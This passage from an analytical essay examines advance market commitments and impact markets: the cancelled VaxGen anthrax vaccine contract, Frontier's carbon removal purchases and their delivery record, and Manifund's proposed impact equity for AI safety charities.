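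This was a demanding schedule for a vaccine still in trials. In May 2006 GAO's *Anthrax* warned that the contract's milestones left little room for delay, although vaccine makers often have trouble with testing and production even in the best circumstances. VaxGen's vaccine then had a stability problem, a serious defect in a product meant for storage, and the FDA blocked its next trial. The health department had set a deadline of 18 December for starting that trial. CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) reports that the department cancelled the contract the next day.

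VaxGen was not solely to blame. While it was working on the new vaccine, the government bought an older one, BioThrax, as a stopgap, and VaxGen complained that this raised the standard its own product had to meet. GAO found that confusion over the acceptance criteria had made it significantly harder for the company to keep to its timetable. An AMC's fixed specification and independent committee are meant to prevent such confusion, but clearer criteria would not have solved the vaccine's instability.

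The cancellation freed the $877.5 million for other purchases, as is supposed to happen with pull funding. But the government had lost two years and still had no new vaccine. It also had to keep replacing the old one, BioThrax, because the doses in the stockpile would start to expire in 2008 (GAO, 2007). GAO also reported that the health department was preparing to invite new bids without having analysed why the first contract failed, and that biotechnology firms now doubted whether the government could define what it wanted.

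The failure of VaxGen's contract does not mean the whole programme failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* lists about $2.3 billion in awards, including contracts for products against smallpox, botulinum toxin and radiation. Without VaxGen's contract, the total is more than $1.4 billion.

BioShield's planners had hoped that large contracts would attract big drug companies. Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* reports that small companies like VaxGen came forward instead, which had less money to keep them going until delivery.

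Congress responded by adding push funding. On the day the health department cancelled the contract, President Bush signed a law that reorganised BioShield's management and put more money into the firms doing the work, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Crooks and Liars' *HHS cancels contract for anthrax vaccine* (2006). The law also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which helps pay for late-stage development, when a company has used up its research grants but has no product to deliver yet. This gives small firms a better chance of supplying the stockpile, though the government now shares the loss when one fails.

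## The Frontier commitment to buy carbon removal

Frontier is the main AMC outside health, and it is funded by companies rather than governments. It buys permanent carbon removal, in which a supplier takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it for more than a thousand years. In climate models, limiting warming to 1.5°C requires about 6 billion tonnes of removal a year by 2050. By 2021, companies had permanently removed fewer than 10,000 tonnes in total. They had few customers because a tonne of removal benefits the buyer no more than anyone else.

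### The pledge and its size

In 2022 Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched Frontier with $925 million to spend on carbon removal by 2030. Stripe owns Frontier, whose staff vet suppliers and negotiate contracts for the buyers. Under the criteria in Frontier's *Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta, and McKinsey launch advance market commitment*, a method should store carbon for over 1,000 years without competing for arable land. It should also have a path to costing less than $100 a tonne and removing more than half a billion tonnes a year.

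Nan Ransohoff, who helped to start Frontier, explains the size of the pledge in Works in Progress' *How to start an advance market commitment* (2024). In principle, an AMC has to cover the gap between what a product costs and what its long-term buyers will pay, until the cost falls far enough for those buyers to take over. If c(q) is the cost of a tonne once suppliers have removed q tonnes in all, and p is the long-term price, the fund must cover

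c(q) − p

on every tonne until c(q) falls to p.

The total funding needed is uncertain because it depends heavily on how fast the cost of removal falls. As an invented example, suppose removal costs $500 a tonne after the first million tonnes, long-term buyers will pay $100, and the cost falls by 15 per cent each time the total tonnage removed doubles. The cost reaches $100 after about 960 million tonnes, and covering the gap between cost and price until then takes about $29 billion. That figure drops to about $6 billion if each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, and rises to over $700 billion if each cuts it by only 10 per cent.

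The founders' very rough estimate was tens of billions of dollars, far more than they could raise. They aimed for $1 billion because the world had spent only about $30 million on permanent carbon removal by then, and a thirtyfold increase might persuade suppliers to start building. They hoped governments would create a larger market before the money ran out. Ransohoff writes that Frontier "risks being a bridge to nowhere" if governments don't.

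One of the economists advising Frontier's founders asked whether the plan was an AMC. Unlike the pneumococcal scheme, Frontier buys expensive tonnes of carbon removal from young companies and has to judge which of them could later remove carbon cheaply, so it chooses its suppliers and sets no standard price. The shared pledge resembles an AMC, but each contract is closer to an advance purchase agreement.

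This gives Frontier's staff a lot of discretion. *Frontier as CDR market steward* argues that a dominant early buyer has power in the market beyond the money it supplies. A founder deciding whether to start a company therefore has to guess what Frontier will like as well as whether the technology will work. The founder must also trust the buyers to pay. They commit to a total and a yearly spending schedule, but nobody holds their money in escrow the way the World Bank did for the vaccine donors.

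### Prepurchases and offtakes

Frontier uses two kinds of contract. One is the prepurchase, which is for companies that are just starting. The buyers typically pay $500,000 up front for a small quantity of removal and can lose the money if the technology fails, so in practice a prepurchase is push funding.

Most of the money is for offtakes, which are binding agreements to buy a set number of tonnes at a set price if the supplier delivers them. Bebbington (2024), in *Publishing Frontier’s offtake agreement template*, describes the usual sequence:

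1. The supplier and the buyers sign as early as possible, so that the supplier can show the contract to lenders.
2. The supplier finishes its designs, obtains permits and gets the buyers' approval for the method of measurement. The buyers can leave if it can't meet these conditions.
3. Once it has met them, the buyers must pay for any tonnes that match the agreed description. Lenders usually release their money at this point, and construction begins.
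4. The supplier demonstrates that the finished plant works.
5. The supplier removes carbon, an outside body verifies the removal and issues credits, and the buyers pay.

The contract strictly limits when buyers can withdraw, because a bank will not lend against a promise that the buyer can easily escape. It is lenient towards suppliers, who can deliver late or fall somewhat short. If a supplier misses a minimum quantity, the buyers can end the contract but cannot claim damages. Bebbington explains that heavy penalties would drive away start-ups, some of whose technologies are bound to fail. A signed contract is therefore much better evidence of what buyers will pay than of what suppliers will deliver.

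Frontier's contracts also have no tail price. Buyers have the right to be offered a supplier's later tonnes first, but the supplier sets the price.

Frontier's deals with Vaulted Deep, which injects organic waste deep underground, show how an offtake can follow a prepurchase. In September 2023 Frontier's buyers prepurchased 1,666 tonnes of carbon removal, and Vaulted delivered all of it. In May 2024 the buyers signed an offtake to pay $58.3 million for another 152,480 tonnes between 2024 and 2027, according to Bioenergy News' *Frontier facilitates $58.3m biomass carbon removal and storage deal with Vaulted Deep*. That is about $382 a tonne. On 2 October Vaulted Deep (2024) announced its first delivery under the offtake.

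Vaulted removed 12,000 tonnes in 2024, more than any other carbon removal company, according to Frontier's *Annual update 2024* (2025). Even if every tonne had counted towards the offtake, the buyers would have owed only $4.6 million by the end of the year. Vaulted would then have to remove about 47,000 tonnes a year, nearly four times its 2024 total, to complete the contract by the end of 2027.

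### Tonnes contracted and tonnes delivered

Frontier's buyers have pledged $1.8 billion, including $915 million added in June 2026. Frontier's *Progress*, a public dashboard updated in October 2026, lists contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tonnes. Suppliers have delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5 per cent of the contracted amount. At the average contract price of about $370 a tonne, those deliveries are worth about $34 million.

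The share delivered is rising quickly. In 2024, Latitude Media's *Is Frontier succeeding in creating demand for carbon removal* reported 1,716 tonnes delivered out of nearly 600,000. More than two-thirds of all deliveries to date have come since November 2025.

Much of the gap is due to timing, since many suppliers signed contracts before building their plants. Rink (2026) estimates in *Durable CDR Market Update* that suppliers in the wider market have delivered about 3 per cent of contracted tonnes. Excluding Microsoft and Frontier, which mostly sign long contracts, the share is about 13 per cent.

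But suppliers are also running late. Frontier's *Annual update 2025* (2026) reports trouble keeping equipment working as companies scaled up, slow verification by registries, and long waits for places to store the carbon dioxide. Some companies delivered less than they had promised, and Frontier expects that some tonnes will never be delivered.

In 2024, Frontier's suppliers began building plants with a total capacity of about 600,000 tonnes a year, and in 2025 they began building another 1.4 million tonnes of annual capacity. Frontier says the plants begun in 2025 will raise deliveries to 62 times that year's level. That is roughly 1.4 million tonnes a year, so the forecast assumes that new kinds of plant will run at full capacity.

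The table compares what Frontier pays now with its estimates of the price at very large scale. The current prices come from Frontier's *Purchasing perspectives*, and the estimates come from its *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

| Method | Tonnes contracted | Average offtake price | Range of current prices | Estimated price at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
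| Storing carbon from plants and organic waste | 1.1 million | $332 | $214–690 | $60–200 |
| Spreading crushed rock on fields (enhanced weathering) | 333,000 | $362 | $270–500 | $75–200 |
| Marine methods | 249,000 | Not given | $238–1,979 | $70–200, for adding alkaline material to the sea |
| Capturing carbon dioxide from air with machines (direct air capture) | 141,000 | $715 | $394–1,818 | $200–300 |
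| Mineralisation | 7,800 | Not given | $227–2,515 | $80–120, for crushed rock left in the open |

Frontier estimates that direct air capture will not meet the original target of $100 a tonne. The other methods might, but only if their costs end up near the low end of Frontier's estimated ranges. These estimates are also unstable. In January 2026 Frontier was increasingly confident that crushed rock left in the open could remove carbon for less than $80 a tonne, but by June its estimated range started at $80.

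Contract prices do not yet appear to have fallen overall. The dashboard's figures imply an average of about $415 a tonne for contracts added since November 2025, compared with $363 for earlier ones, though a change in the mix of removal methods may explain the rise.

A low contract price doesn't prove that costs are low. In 2023 the start-up CarbonCapture agreed to remove 45,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2028 for $20 million, according to Axios' *Big corporate deals bolster efforts to corral carbon* (2023). That is about $440 a tonne, well below today's average for direct air capture. But the Payne Institute's *DAC's Recent Cost Curve Signals* notes that the company had already delayed its first plant, so the price was still a forecast of what it could achieve.

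### What Frontier caused, and what Microsoft caused

About a dozen companies were working on permanent removal when Frontier started, and there are now hundreds. DT Next's *Nascent market* reports that they have raised more than $5 billion. At the end of 2023, Frontier surveyed the founders of its newest group of prepurchase companies. Of these founders, 71 per cent said Frontier's launch had played a part in their decision to start a company, and 94 per cent said Frontier had sped up their progress. The survey was anonymous, but it included only companies that had received Frontier's money, not those Frontier had rejected.

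By the end of 2024, Frontier's buyers had been the first customers in 26 of their 33 prepurchases, and the first to sign an offtake with the supplier in 9 of their 11 offtakes. Some of these suppliers might have found another customer a year later, but early sales matter a good deal to a start-up.

Frontier cannot take credit for the whole industry, however, because Microsoft, which entered the market in 2020, two years before Frontier, bought far more. Using data from the tracking firm CDR.fyi, Rink puts Microsoft's share of all disclosed purchases of durable removal at 78.5 per cent by April 2026. All buyers together contracted 30.4 million tonnes in 2025 alone, more than sixteen times what Frontier has contracted since it began. An investor in 2024 would have had good reason to care more about Microsoft's plans than Frontier's.

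Frontier's influence is easier to see in the choice of methods. Across the market, 96 per cent of the tonnes bought in 2025 came from methods that store carbon from plants and waste. But about 40 per cent of Frontier's tonnes come from other methods, and young companies using those methods have few other buyers.

In April 2026 Microsoft told some suppliers that it was pausing new purchases. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Cuts Purchases Of Carbon Removals By 80% Amid AI Push* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that by mid-July Microsoft had bought 8.55 million tonnes that year, about 80 per cent less than in the same period of 2025, and that the whole market had fallen by 66 per cent to 18 million tonnes. These totals cover more kinds of removal than Rink's. They imply that other buyers bought roughly 10 million tonnes in each period, so Microsoft accounted for almost all of the fall.

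Microsoft is still in the market. It accounted for nearly half of purchases, and in June it agreed to buy about 37,000 tonnes from Alt Carbon, an Indian company (Servan, 2026, *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*). But other buyers have not filled the gap, and Rink doubts that government policy will do so before 2029.

Frontier will use its new money to make about 10 to 15 larger bets than before, with contracts of eight to ten years that may run as late as 2040. Each supplier will need a plausible route to public money or legally required demand by the time its contract ends. This requirement is a sensible response to the risk that suppliers will then have no buyers, but it makes Frontier's success depend on politics. Schumer (2026), in *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up*, describes mixed political support for carbon removal.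 Frontier thinks yearly demand must reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2050.

### Measuring removal in fields and oceans

The carbon dioxide removed by enhanced weathering is much harder to measure than the number of vaccine doses UNICEF received. A company spreads crushed alkaline rock on farmland, where it reacts with carbon dioxide to form bicarbonate, which rivers carry to the sea. The company knows how much rock it spread, but the buyer pays for the carbon removed, and the reaction takes place slowly across whole fields and river systems.

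Enhanced weathering companies now rely on direct measurements of the soil. Removing a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year this way would mean treating about a billion acres, and Frontier thinks companies would have to switch to models. Companies that add alkaline material to the ocean already depend on models, since the water spreads out as it absorbs carbon dioxide. Enhanced weathering and marine methods make up nearly a third of Frontier's contracted tonnes.

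Frontier deals with this in its contracts by paying only for credits that an outside issuer has verified under an agreed set of measurement rules, called a protocol. No independent registry or protocol covered permanent removal when Frontier began, but both enhanced weathering and ocean methods have now produced verified deliveries. Frontier also worked with Microsoft and a Yale research centre on principles for buyers of enhanced weathering.

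The protocol can change during a contract if the science changes, but the price and the contracted quantity stay the same. Suppose a supplier expects credits for 10,000 tonnes at $360 per tonne, or $3.6 million. New research then shows that a fifth of the carbon escapes before it reaches the sea. Under a corrected protocol, the same work earns credits for 8,000 tonnes, or $2.88 million. The loss of $720,000 might be enough to make the supplier miss a loan payment. For this reason, neither side can change the protocol alone, which protects the supplier from a buyer who wants to pay less. The potential loss also gives the supplier a financial reason to resist better measurement.

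Overcounting is harder to prevent than underpayment because both sides can gain from it. The supplier gets paid, and the buyer can claim progress towards its climate target whether or not the carbon stays out of the air. The buyer's main reason to insist on accuracy is its reputation, plus any sincere interest in the climate. Independent measurement must therefore guard against useless products, as the countries' copayment did in the vaccine scheme.

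Doubts about measurement already affect what companies buy. Rink reports that these doubts have slowed enhanced weathering and marine removal, while measurement is relatively clear for methods based on plants and waste. American University's *Observations from CDR in 2025* (2026) raises the question of how much the closure of the ocean company Running Tide in 2024 discouraged investment in marine methods generally.

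### Too small, or a distraction?

In total, suppliers have delivered to Frontier less than one part in 60,000 of the carbon removal that the models estimate will be needed each year by 2050. Ransohoff accepts that the original pledge could never pay for removal on that scale, but argues that it could get companies started and give governments time to act. That is reasonable if governments do act, but otherwise most of the money will have bought expensive carbon removal and some engineering knowledge.

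A more basic objection is that the prospect of removal lets companies go on polluting. TITiPI's *Frontier Climate* (2024), a protest written as a software bug report, attacks permanent removal as speculative accounting and a techno-solutionist promise. Frontier has said since its launch that "radical emissions reductions" are essential and that removal must supplement them.

A statement of intent does not guarantee how companies will behave. Microsoft, the largest buyer of removal, increased its emissions by 25 per cent last year, but the cause was its demand for electricity for AI, and nobody has shown that it would have emitted less without the credits. Frontier's credits also cost $370 a tonne, and companies that want to avoid cutting emissions have cheaper ways to meet voluntary targets. A stronger form of the objection is that the hope of cheap removal later could weaken support for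 cuts now.

For donors, the question is whether their money would do more elsewhere. The charity evaluator Giving Green recommends Frontier to businesses in its *Frontier Recommendation*, but is unsure how close Frontier comes to the cost-effectiveness of Giving Green's top nonprofits, most of which work on policy. A company that can spend money only on its own climate target may not be able to fund those nonprofits instead.

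### Ransohoff's advice to the next founders

Ransohoff thinks an AMC suits a product that people can describe without knowing who will make it. Uncertain demand should be holding suppliers back, and they should still need help after the product is invented. She advises founders to test specific terms on real buyers and suppliers and not to copy an earlier AMC too closely. Frontier's team was texting with roughly ten potential buyers and five suppliers while it designed the scheme. It also relied on someone inside each company to argue for an unusual purchase.

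Ransohoff would move quickly again. Frontier took seven months to go from idea to launch, and its founders started with $925 million rather than wait to reach $1 billion. A few months later the economy worsened and many companies laid off staff. She suspects that a slower launch might have failed.

The team also found that its message reached too few potential founders outside the United States. Its first offtake contract grew to cover so many unlikely events that suppliers began to worry about what was hidden in it. Bebbington writes that negotiations fell from six months to two after a single lawyer rewrote the contract in simpler terms. She also recommends involving lenders early, even though they don't sign the contract. By 2024 Frontier needed about sixteen staff to choose suppliers, negotiate and check deliveries, so a new AMC should budget for much more than its launch.

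Ransohoff believes that good teams are scarcer than money, but Frontier's history only partly supports this. Its founders approached nearly 100 companies and most were not interested, even though Stripe and its customers were already on course to provide a meaningful share of the billion dollars. A capable team without a buyer like Stripe might find it much harder to raise the money.

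## How impact equity would work

Frontier's staff choose its suppliers and negotiate prices. With impact equity, donors would choose which charities to fund and set prices by trading shares in them. In 2026 the charity Manifund published a detailed proposal for such a market, with a demonstration website for five AI safety nonprofits. The website estimates what past donations would be worth if the nonprofits had given donors shares in return. Those donors received no shares, and none have been traded, so every price and return on the site is hypothetical.

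### From certificates to shares

The idea goes back to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Certificates of impact* (2014), he imagines investors who pay for work on a malaria vaccine. If the project succeeds, they receive an impact certificate, a tradable claim to the credit for the work, which they can sell to a philanthropist who wants to fight malaria. Each possible buyer decides how much the vaccine is worth and how far the project was responsible for it.

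The system depends on a convention that buyers treat owning the certificate for a good deed as equivalent to having done the deed. Someone who would spend $100 to bring the deed about should then be willing to pay $100 for the certificate to a person who has already done it. Only the person or group that did the work may issue the certificate. Each piece of work can have only one certificate, though its owners can divide it.

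Christiano saw that buyers would often pay more than the work required. If the most expensive worthwhile work towards a goal needs $100 per unit of good, every certificate for that goal should trade at around $100 a unit, including those for work that cost $10 or that people would have done anyway. In his example, particle physicists do research that happens to help cosmologists, and funders of cosmology buy the physicists' certificates, paying for research they would have had for free. He guessed that the market would lead people to do enough cheap, neglected work to justify such windfalls. The pneumococcal scheme may likewise have rewarded firms for capacity they already planned to build.

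A certificate covers one piece of work, which is awkward when a charity's projects depend on each other. Christiano later suggested that a charity could instead sell shares in everything it does, which he called altruistic equity. Before a fundraiser, the charity announces a valuation of its total impact, and donors receive new shares at that price. At a valuation of $100 million, a donor who gives $500,000 receives 0.5 ÷ 100.5 of the total, or just under 0.5 per cent, and everyone else's stake shrinks by the same proportion. The charity should accept the gift if it expects the money to raise its total impact by more than that.

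The valuation a charity chooses gives donors information. A charity that asks too high a price will not reach its fundraising goal, and one that asks too little gives away more credit than it needs. Donors now try to work out how much more money each charity can use, and Christiano thought they could learn much of this from the price. He also expected the most enthusiastic donors to fund each charity, which spares the others some effort but leaves the charity dependent on fewer people.

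Christiano's version did not depend on reselling shares. He meant it mainly to help donors and staff understand how much each had contributed, and he acknowledged that nobody would have an outside incentive to be honest. He thought a first trial would probably fail but would be worth running for the lessons. He also left open what the shares should cover. Past work often makes later work possible, so a charity that sells only its future impact has to draw an arbitrary line between the two. If it also sells its past impact, the people who supported the old work may not care for the new work.

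*Impact Shares For Speculative Projects* (Elizabeth, 2022) describes a small attempt to use shares in a real project. The blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand and her friend Jasen Murray were starting research too vague for an ordinary grant application, and they wanted a record of who deserved credit for it. They agreed to give themselves equal numbers of new shares each week. A funder would pay the project's estimated value divided by the number of shares for each share. If the project was worth $10,000 and had 100 shares, one share would cost $100.

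They had no market to estimate the project's value, so they planned to value it themselves and perhaps ask a few other people, which Van Nostrand called a pretty big flaw. They also considered awarding shares for each blog post or insight, but dropped the idea because two friends can agree on each other's overall contribution and still hurt each other's feelings over a single piece of work. The agreement was not binding. It shows how founders might keep accounts, but not whether investors would pay for the shares.

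In *Impact Markets*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a system in which profit-seeking investors finance a charitable project and "final oracular funders" buy the impact from them if the project succeeds. Manifund's *YC W24 Application*, a pitch to a start-up incubator, describes a similar plan in which philanthropists award prizes that pay back both investors and founders. Manifund's 2026 proposal drops the profit-seeking investors. Everyone in the market is a donor and can buy early, sell later or do both.

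### What a donation would have bought

Each share in a charity gives its owner an equal part of the charity's impact, past and future. Manifund's example is an imaginary Widget Research Institute (WRI) that starts with 1 million shares. In its first year, Aria gives $200,000 and Ben gives $800,000. In return, WRI creates 250,000 new shares for them, which is 20 per cent of the new total of 1.25 million. Since $1 million bought 20 per cent of the equity, the whole charity is valued at $5 million, or $4 a share.

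In the second year Charlie gives $1.5 million for one sixth of the equity. WRI creates another 250,000 shares, which brings the total to 1.5 million. The valuation is now six times $1.5 million, or $9 million, and each share is worth $6.

| Holder | Shares | Stake after year one | Value | Stake after year two | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original holders | 1,000,000 | 80% | $4 million | 66.7% | $6 million |
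| Aria | 50,000 | 4% | $200,000 | 3.3% | $300,000 |
| Ben | 200,000 | 16% | $800,000 | 13.3% | $1.2 million |
| Charlie | 250,000 | – | – | 16.7% | $1.5 million |

Aria and Ben own a smaller part of WRI than before, but on paper they have made 50 per cent.

The demonstration assumes that each charity sells a fifth of its equity in its first year, a sixth in its second, a seventh in its third and so on. Counting the first year as year 0, the fraction is 1/(t + 5) in year t. Although the fraction falls, the number of new shares never changes. If the charity has created 250,000 shares in every earlier year, it enters year t with 250,000 × (t + 4). The number of new shares, N, must then satisfy

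N ÷ [250,000 × (t + 4) + N] = 1 ÷ (t + 5),

and the solution is N = 250,000.

Every year's donors therefore divide the same number of shares, and the price of a share is the year's fundraising divided by 250,000. If M is the total that a charity raises in a year, a gift made in year s and valued in year t has a return of

M(t) ÷ M(s).

For Aria and Ben, this is $1.5 million ÷ $1 million, or 1.5. As long as the charity raises money every year, nothing else affects the result.

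The site's most striking figures come from growth in annual fundraising. A $343,000 grant in 2022 to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, would now be worth more than $4 million, because MATS's latest annual fundraising is about 12 times what it was in 2022. An $86,000 grant in 2017 to what became Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, would have been worth $6.5 million at its peak, because Lightcone raised roughly 76 times as much in its best year as in 2017.

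Manifund chose a fifth for the first round because start-ups sell about that much. It also reasons that if a charity raises $1 million in its first year and does $1 million worth of good in each of five years, a fifth of the total repays the first donors. This holds only if the charity never raises money again. With a round every year, the first donors' stake shrinks to a ninth by year five, or about $556,000 of the $5 million. Manifund offers the schedule as a default and would let charities and donors negotiate other terms.

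### The 53-fold return on Timaeus

Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, began as a six-month project. In August 2023 it received its first funding, $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors, people who use their own judgement to award grants from budgets Manifund gives them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 that autumn. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work.

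*When you donate can matter more than where* credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of that grant, or $32 million. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and $32 million is 53 times as much. At that rate the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million. The result rests on several assumptions, some of which Manifund states:

- Timaeus deserves 20 per cent of the credit for Resolution's grant. Manifund considers this conservative because about half of the founding team came from Timaeus. At 5 per cent the return would be 13-fold, and at 50 per cent it would be 133-fold.
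- All the gifts of 2023 belong to a single round. If Timaeus had held one round in August and another in the autumn, with the same number of shares in each, the regrantors would have made 224 times their money and the Survival and Flourishing Fund 70 times.
- Timaeus sold the same number of shares each year. If it had instead sold a fifth of its equity every year, later rounds would have diluted the first donors more, and the return would be 27-fold.
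- The whole $160 million counts as one year's fundraising. If Resolution spread the money over four years and Manifund counted a quarter of it, the return would again be 13-fold.
- Somebody would have bought the regrantors' shares at the implied price. Coefficient Giving made a grant to a charity and bought nothing from earlier donors.

The last assumption is a strong one. On the demonstration's schedule, Timaeus sells an eighth of its equity in 2026, its fourth round. If that eighth is worth $32 million, Timaeus's part of the work is worth $256 million. Coefficient Giving may have thought Resolution could use $160 million well without believing that Timaeus's impact was worth $256 million.

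The example is also exceptional. Manifund describes the grant to Resolution as Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety so far, and thinks Timaeus could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. Most other early grants will have done worse. But Manifund's regrantors had spent only $5.2 million in total, so if they could really have sold the stake for $7.6 million, the sale would have paid for all their grants even if the rest were worthless. Venture capital funds often rely on one or two investments in the same way.

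Even a perfect record of fundraising would not show how much difference the first gift made. Jesse Hoogland, the founder of Timaeus, says that Manifund's money let the team start months earlier. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's larger grant arrived the same year, so Timaeus might still have started without Manifund's regrantors, only later. In that case, the regrantors should get credit for the earlier start, not for a share of everything that followed.

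*Regranting in 2026* (2026) applies similar reasoning to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Regrantors gave it $335,000 in 2023, after it had received $2 million from larger funders. Manifund estimates that Apollo's company raised about $20 million in 2026, which would imply a roughly tenfold return. But investors in a company usually hope to make money, so the price they pay reflects expected profits as well as any good they expect Apollo to do.

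### Who would be paid, and in what

To buy impact equity, a donor would make a tax-deductible gift to Manifund. Manifund would credit the donor with a balance to spend on shares and add the proceeds of any sale to that balance. The arrangement resembles a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors direct money to charities over time. If Ben sold his shares in WRI after the second year, he would have $1.2 million to give away instead of the $800,000 he started with, but he could not spend any of it on himself.

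Ben might also gain a reputation. The demonstration ranks donors by the value of their holdings, with Coefficient Giving and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn at the top. Manifund hopes people will trust donors with good records and follow their lead. The ranking is incomplete for now because some large funders do not publish their grants.

In a start-up, founders and employees hold much of the equity. WRI's original million shares would presumably belong to its founders and staff, though the demonstration does not divide them among individuals. On the standard schedule, donors hold n/(n + 4) of a charity's equity after n rounds, which is half after four and 71 per cent after ten.

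Whether this division is fair depends on who would have been hard to replace. Austin Chen, one of Manifund's founders, asked Lightcone what part of its impact a donor should get for $3 million. A reader answered that the staff should probably get most of the credit, since other donors would have come forward but few people could have done the work. Dividing the staff's portion may be even harder. A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that twenty employees can each believe they are responsible for a tenth of a charity's success until somebody publishes a list of shares that has to add up to 100 per cent. Christiano thought it better for people to face this, but he agreed that some might resent the result.

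The law limits what founders and staff can do with their shares. If WRI's founders held the original million shares, their stake would be worth $6 million on paper after the second round. The founders of a company could sell some of their shares and keep the money. American law allows a tax-exempt charity to pay its people reasonable salaries but forbids it to pass its earnings on to insiders such as founders and directors. *Don't default to nonprofit* (Carol N and Austin, 2026), a Manifund piece that Chen co-wrote, adds that a nonprofit cannot legally raise equity capital. Impact equity therefore cannot be ownership in the ordinary sense, and its holders have no claim on the charity's money.

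Selling the shares to an outside donor might not get a founder around the rule, because the most likely buyers are charities and foundations, which also face limits on enriching private individuals. A market that paid investors money they could keep would probably also need approval from securities regulators. Manifund addresses both problems by keeping all the proceeds charitable, so a founder who sells $6 million of impact equity gets $6 million to give to other causes.

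Some founders would value having money to spend on other projects. Chen argues that Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, should have more to spend on promising projects that do not fit his programme. But a funder can give him such a budget without creating shares, as Manifund does with its regrantors. Ben Stewart of the philanthropic adviser Longview, giving his own views, replied that regrantors often fail to spend their budgets because awarding grants well takes a lot of time. People who have just built something successful usually have better uses for their time.

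A researcher or engineer can earn only a salary from charitable impact equity, though that salary can be high. Stewart notes that the head of the Gates Foundation earns $1.7 million a year, and he expects the limit on reasonable pay to rise with the size of the charity. But this helps someone who now runs a large charity much more than someone who did important work at a small one and left. Even if a funder gave the charity more money years later, the charity could not pass the windfall on to the people who had earned it.

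### What the price measures

Critics of the demonstration quickly objected that it values charities by the money they raise rather than the good they do. Under the share formula, if a charity learns to do the same work for half the money, its share price halves. If a charity finishes its work and closes, its donors' shares have no current price.

The problem is worse where one funder supplies most of the money. Lightcone's valuation has fallen in recent years because Coefficient Giving withdrew its support, which is evidence about Coefficient Giving's priorities but perhaps not much evidence about Lightcone. A large funder can also improve its own record. Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus $3.5 million in 2025. If nobody else gave that year, crediting Timaeus with $32 million in 2026 makes the earlier grants look like a ninefold success that Coefficient Giving produced just by giving more.

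Manifund accepts that it wants other signals besides fundraising, but replies that large funders examine a charity's results before deciding how much to give, so the amounts contain some information about impact. It also suggests that somebody could roughly estimate each charity's cost-effectiveness and run markets on those estimates. Actual trading would help too, since a donor who thought Coefficient Giving underrated Lightcone could buy Lightcone's shares cheaply. But that donor would profit only if other funders came to agree.

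A related objection is that the AI boom may bring in far more money than charities can absorb. Manifund replies that a charity could do what a company with eager investors does and give up less equity for each dollar. For example, it could sell 20 per cent of its impact for $5 million instead of $1 million. If it can use only $1 million, it should sell 4 per cent, at the same valuation of $25 million. The demonstration's schedule would record this as $1 million for 20 per cent and value the charity at $5 million. This would make a charity that turned away money it could not use look like a failure, so a real market would have to record the terms that each side agreed.

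Charities also lack a common unit of output. Investors can compare a grocery chain with a software firm by profit, but donors disagree about how to compare a year of healthy human life with a thousand years of healthy life for shrimp. The price of a charity's shares may therefore reflect its keenest supporters' values more than the quality of its work. Manifund argues that opinions about past work tend to converge as the results become clear and moral views develop. That is more plausible when a project has failed than when donors disagree about whether shrimp matter. The five charities on the site all work on AI safety, which makes them easier to compare, but their work still ranges from training researchers to supporting journalists.

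### Who buys in the end

Alexander's version relied on final funders to judge the finished work and pay for it. Manifund does not name any for its new proposal. It asks who the final funders of the stock market are, and suggests that a charity's valuation could likewise become more accurate as donors trade over the years. This comparison leaves out the fact that shareholders can receive dividends, and that a buyer who acquires a whole company gets its future profits. A share in a charity never pays its owner anything, so its cash price depends entirely on finding another donor who wants it.

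Manifund's better argument is that its investors are donors who would be content to keep their shares. Someone who gave $100,000 to a charity that became very successful has done a lot of good, and can say so, even if nobody buys the stake. Manifund also speculates that a future AI might buy the shares. But donors who don't mind keeping their shares would probably have given the money anyway. The prospect of resale changes the behaviour only of people who are counting on the proceeds, for example to fund another project.

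Early donors take a large risk. Suppose one early charity in ten succeeds, shares in the rest are worth nothing, and a donor has a 50% chance of finding a buyer for shares in a successful one. To break even on average, the donor must sell those shares for 20 times what they cost. If a buyer were certain, 10 times would be enough. Unlike a supplier with an AMC contract, the donor cannot make anyone pay, and there is little sign of demand so far. Nobody signed up when Chen proposed a session on impact markets at a conference on the future after advanced AI, where Christiano and Alexander were among the speakers.

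One reader of the proposal asked why a later donor with charitable aims would buy out an earlier one instead of giving the money to the project. Charlie did give to the project, because he bought new shares and WRI received his $1.5 million. If he had bought Ben's shares for $1.2 million, WRI would have received nothing. Ben could have given that money to other charities, and Charlie would have had a claim to credit for work Ben had already paid for.

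Charlie has a good reason to buy Ben's shares if he thinks Ben chooses projects better than he does. Manifund makes this argument, saying that later buyers let skilled early donors reuse their money. But Charlie could instead give Ben the money to distribute. Buying the shares achieves more than that only if people in Ben's position acted differently beforehand because they expected such purchases. For them to expect this, many funders must accept Christiano's convention that owning the credit for a good deed is as valuable as doing it, and keep accepting it when their money could pay for new work instead.

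A simpler rule might achieve part of the same result. Suppose a small, quick funder gives a new charity $50,000, and a large funder later awards it $500,000. The large funder could use $50,000 of that to repay the small funder. This would give small funders a reason to back projects that larger funders are likely to support, which they now have a reason to avoid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar. Nobody has to put a value on the charity's whole impact, but the small funder only gets its money back, so it earns nothing to offset its grants to projects that fail.

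### Ordinary shares in a company

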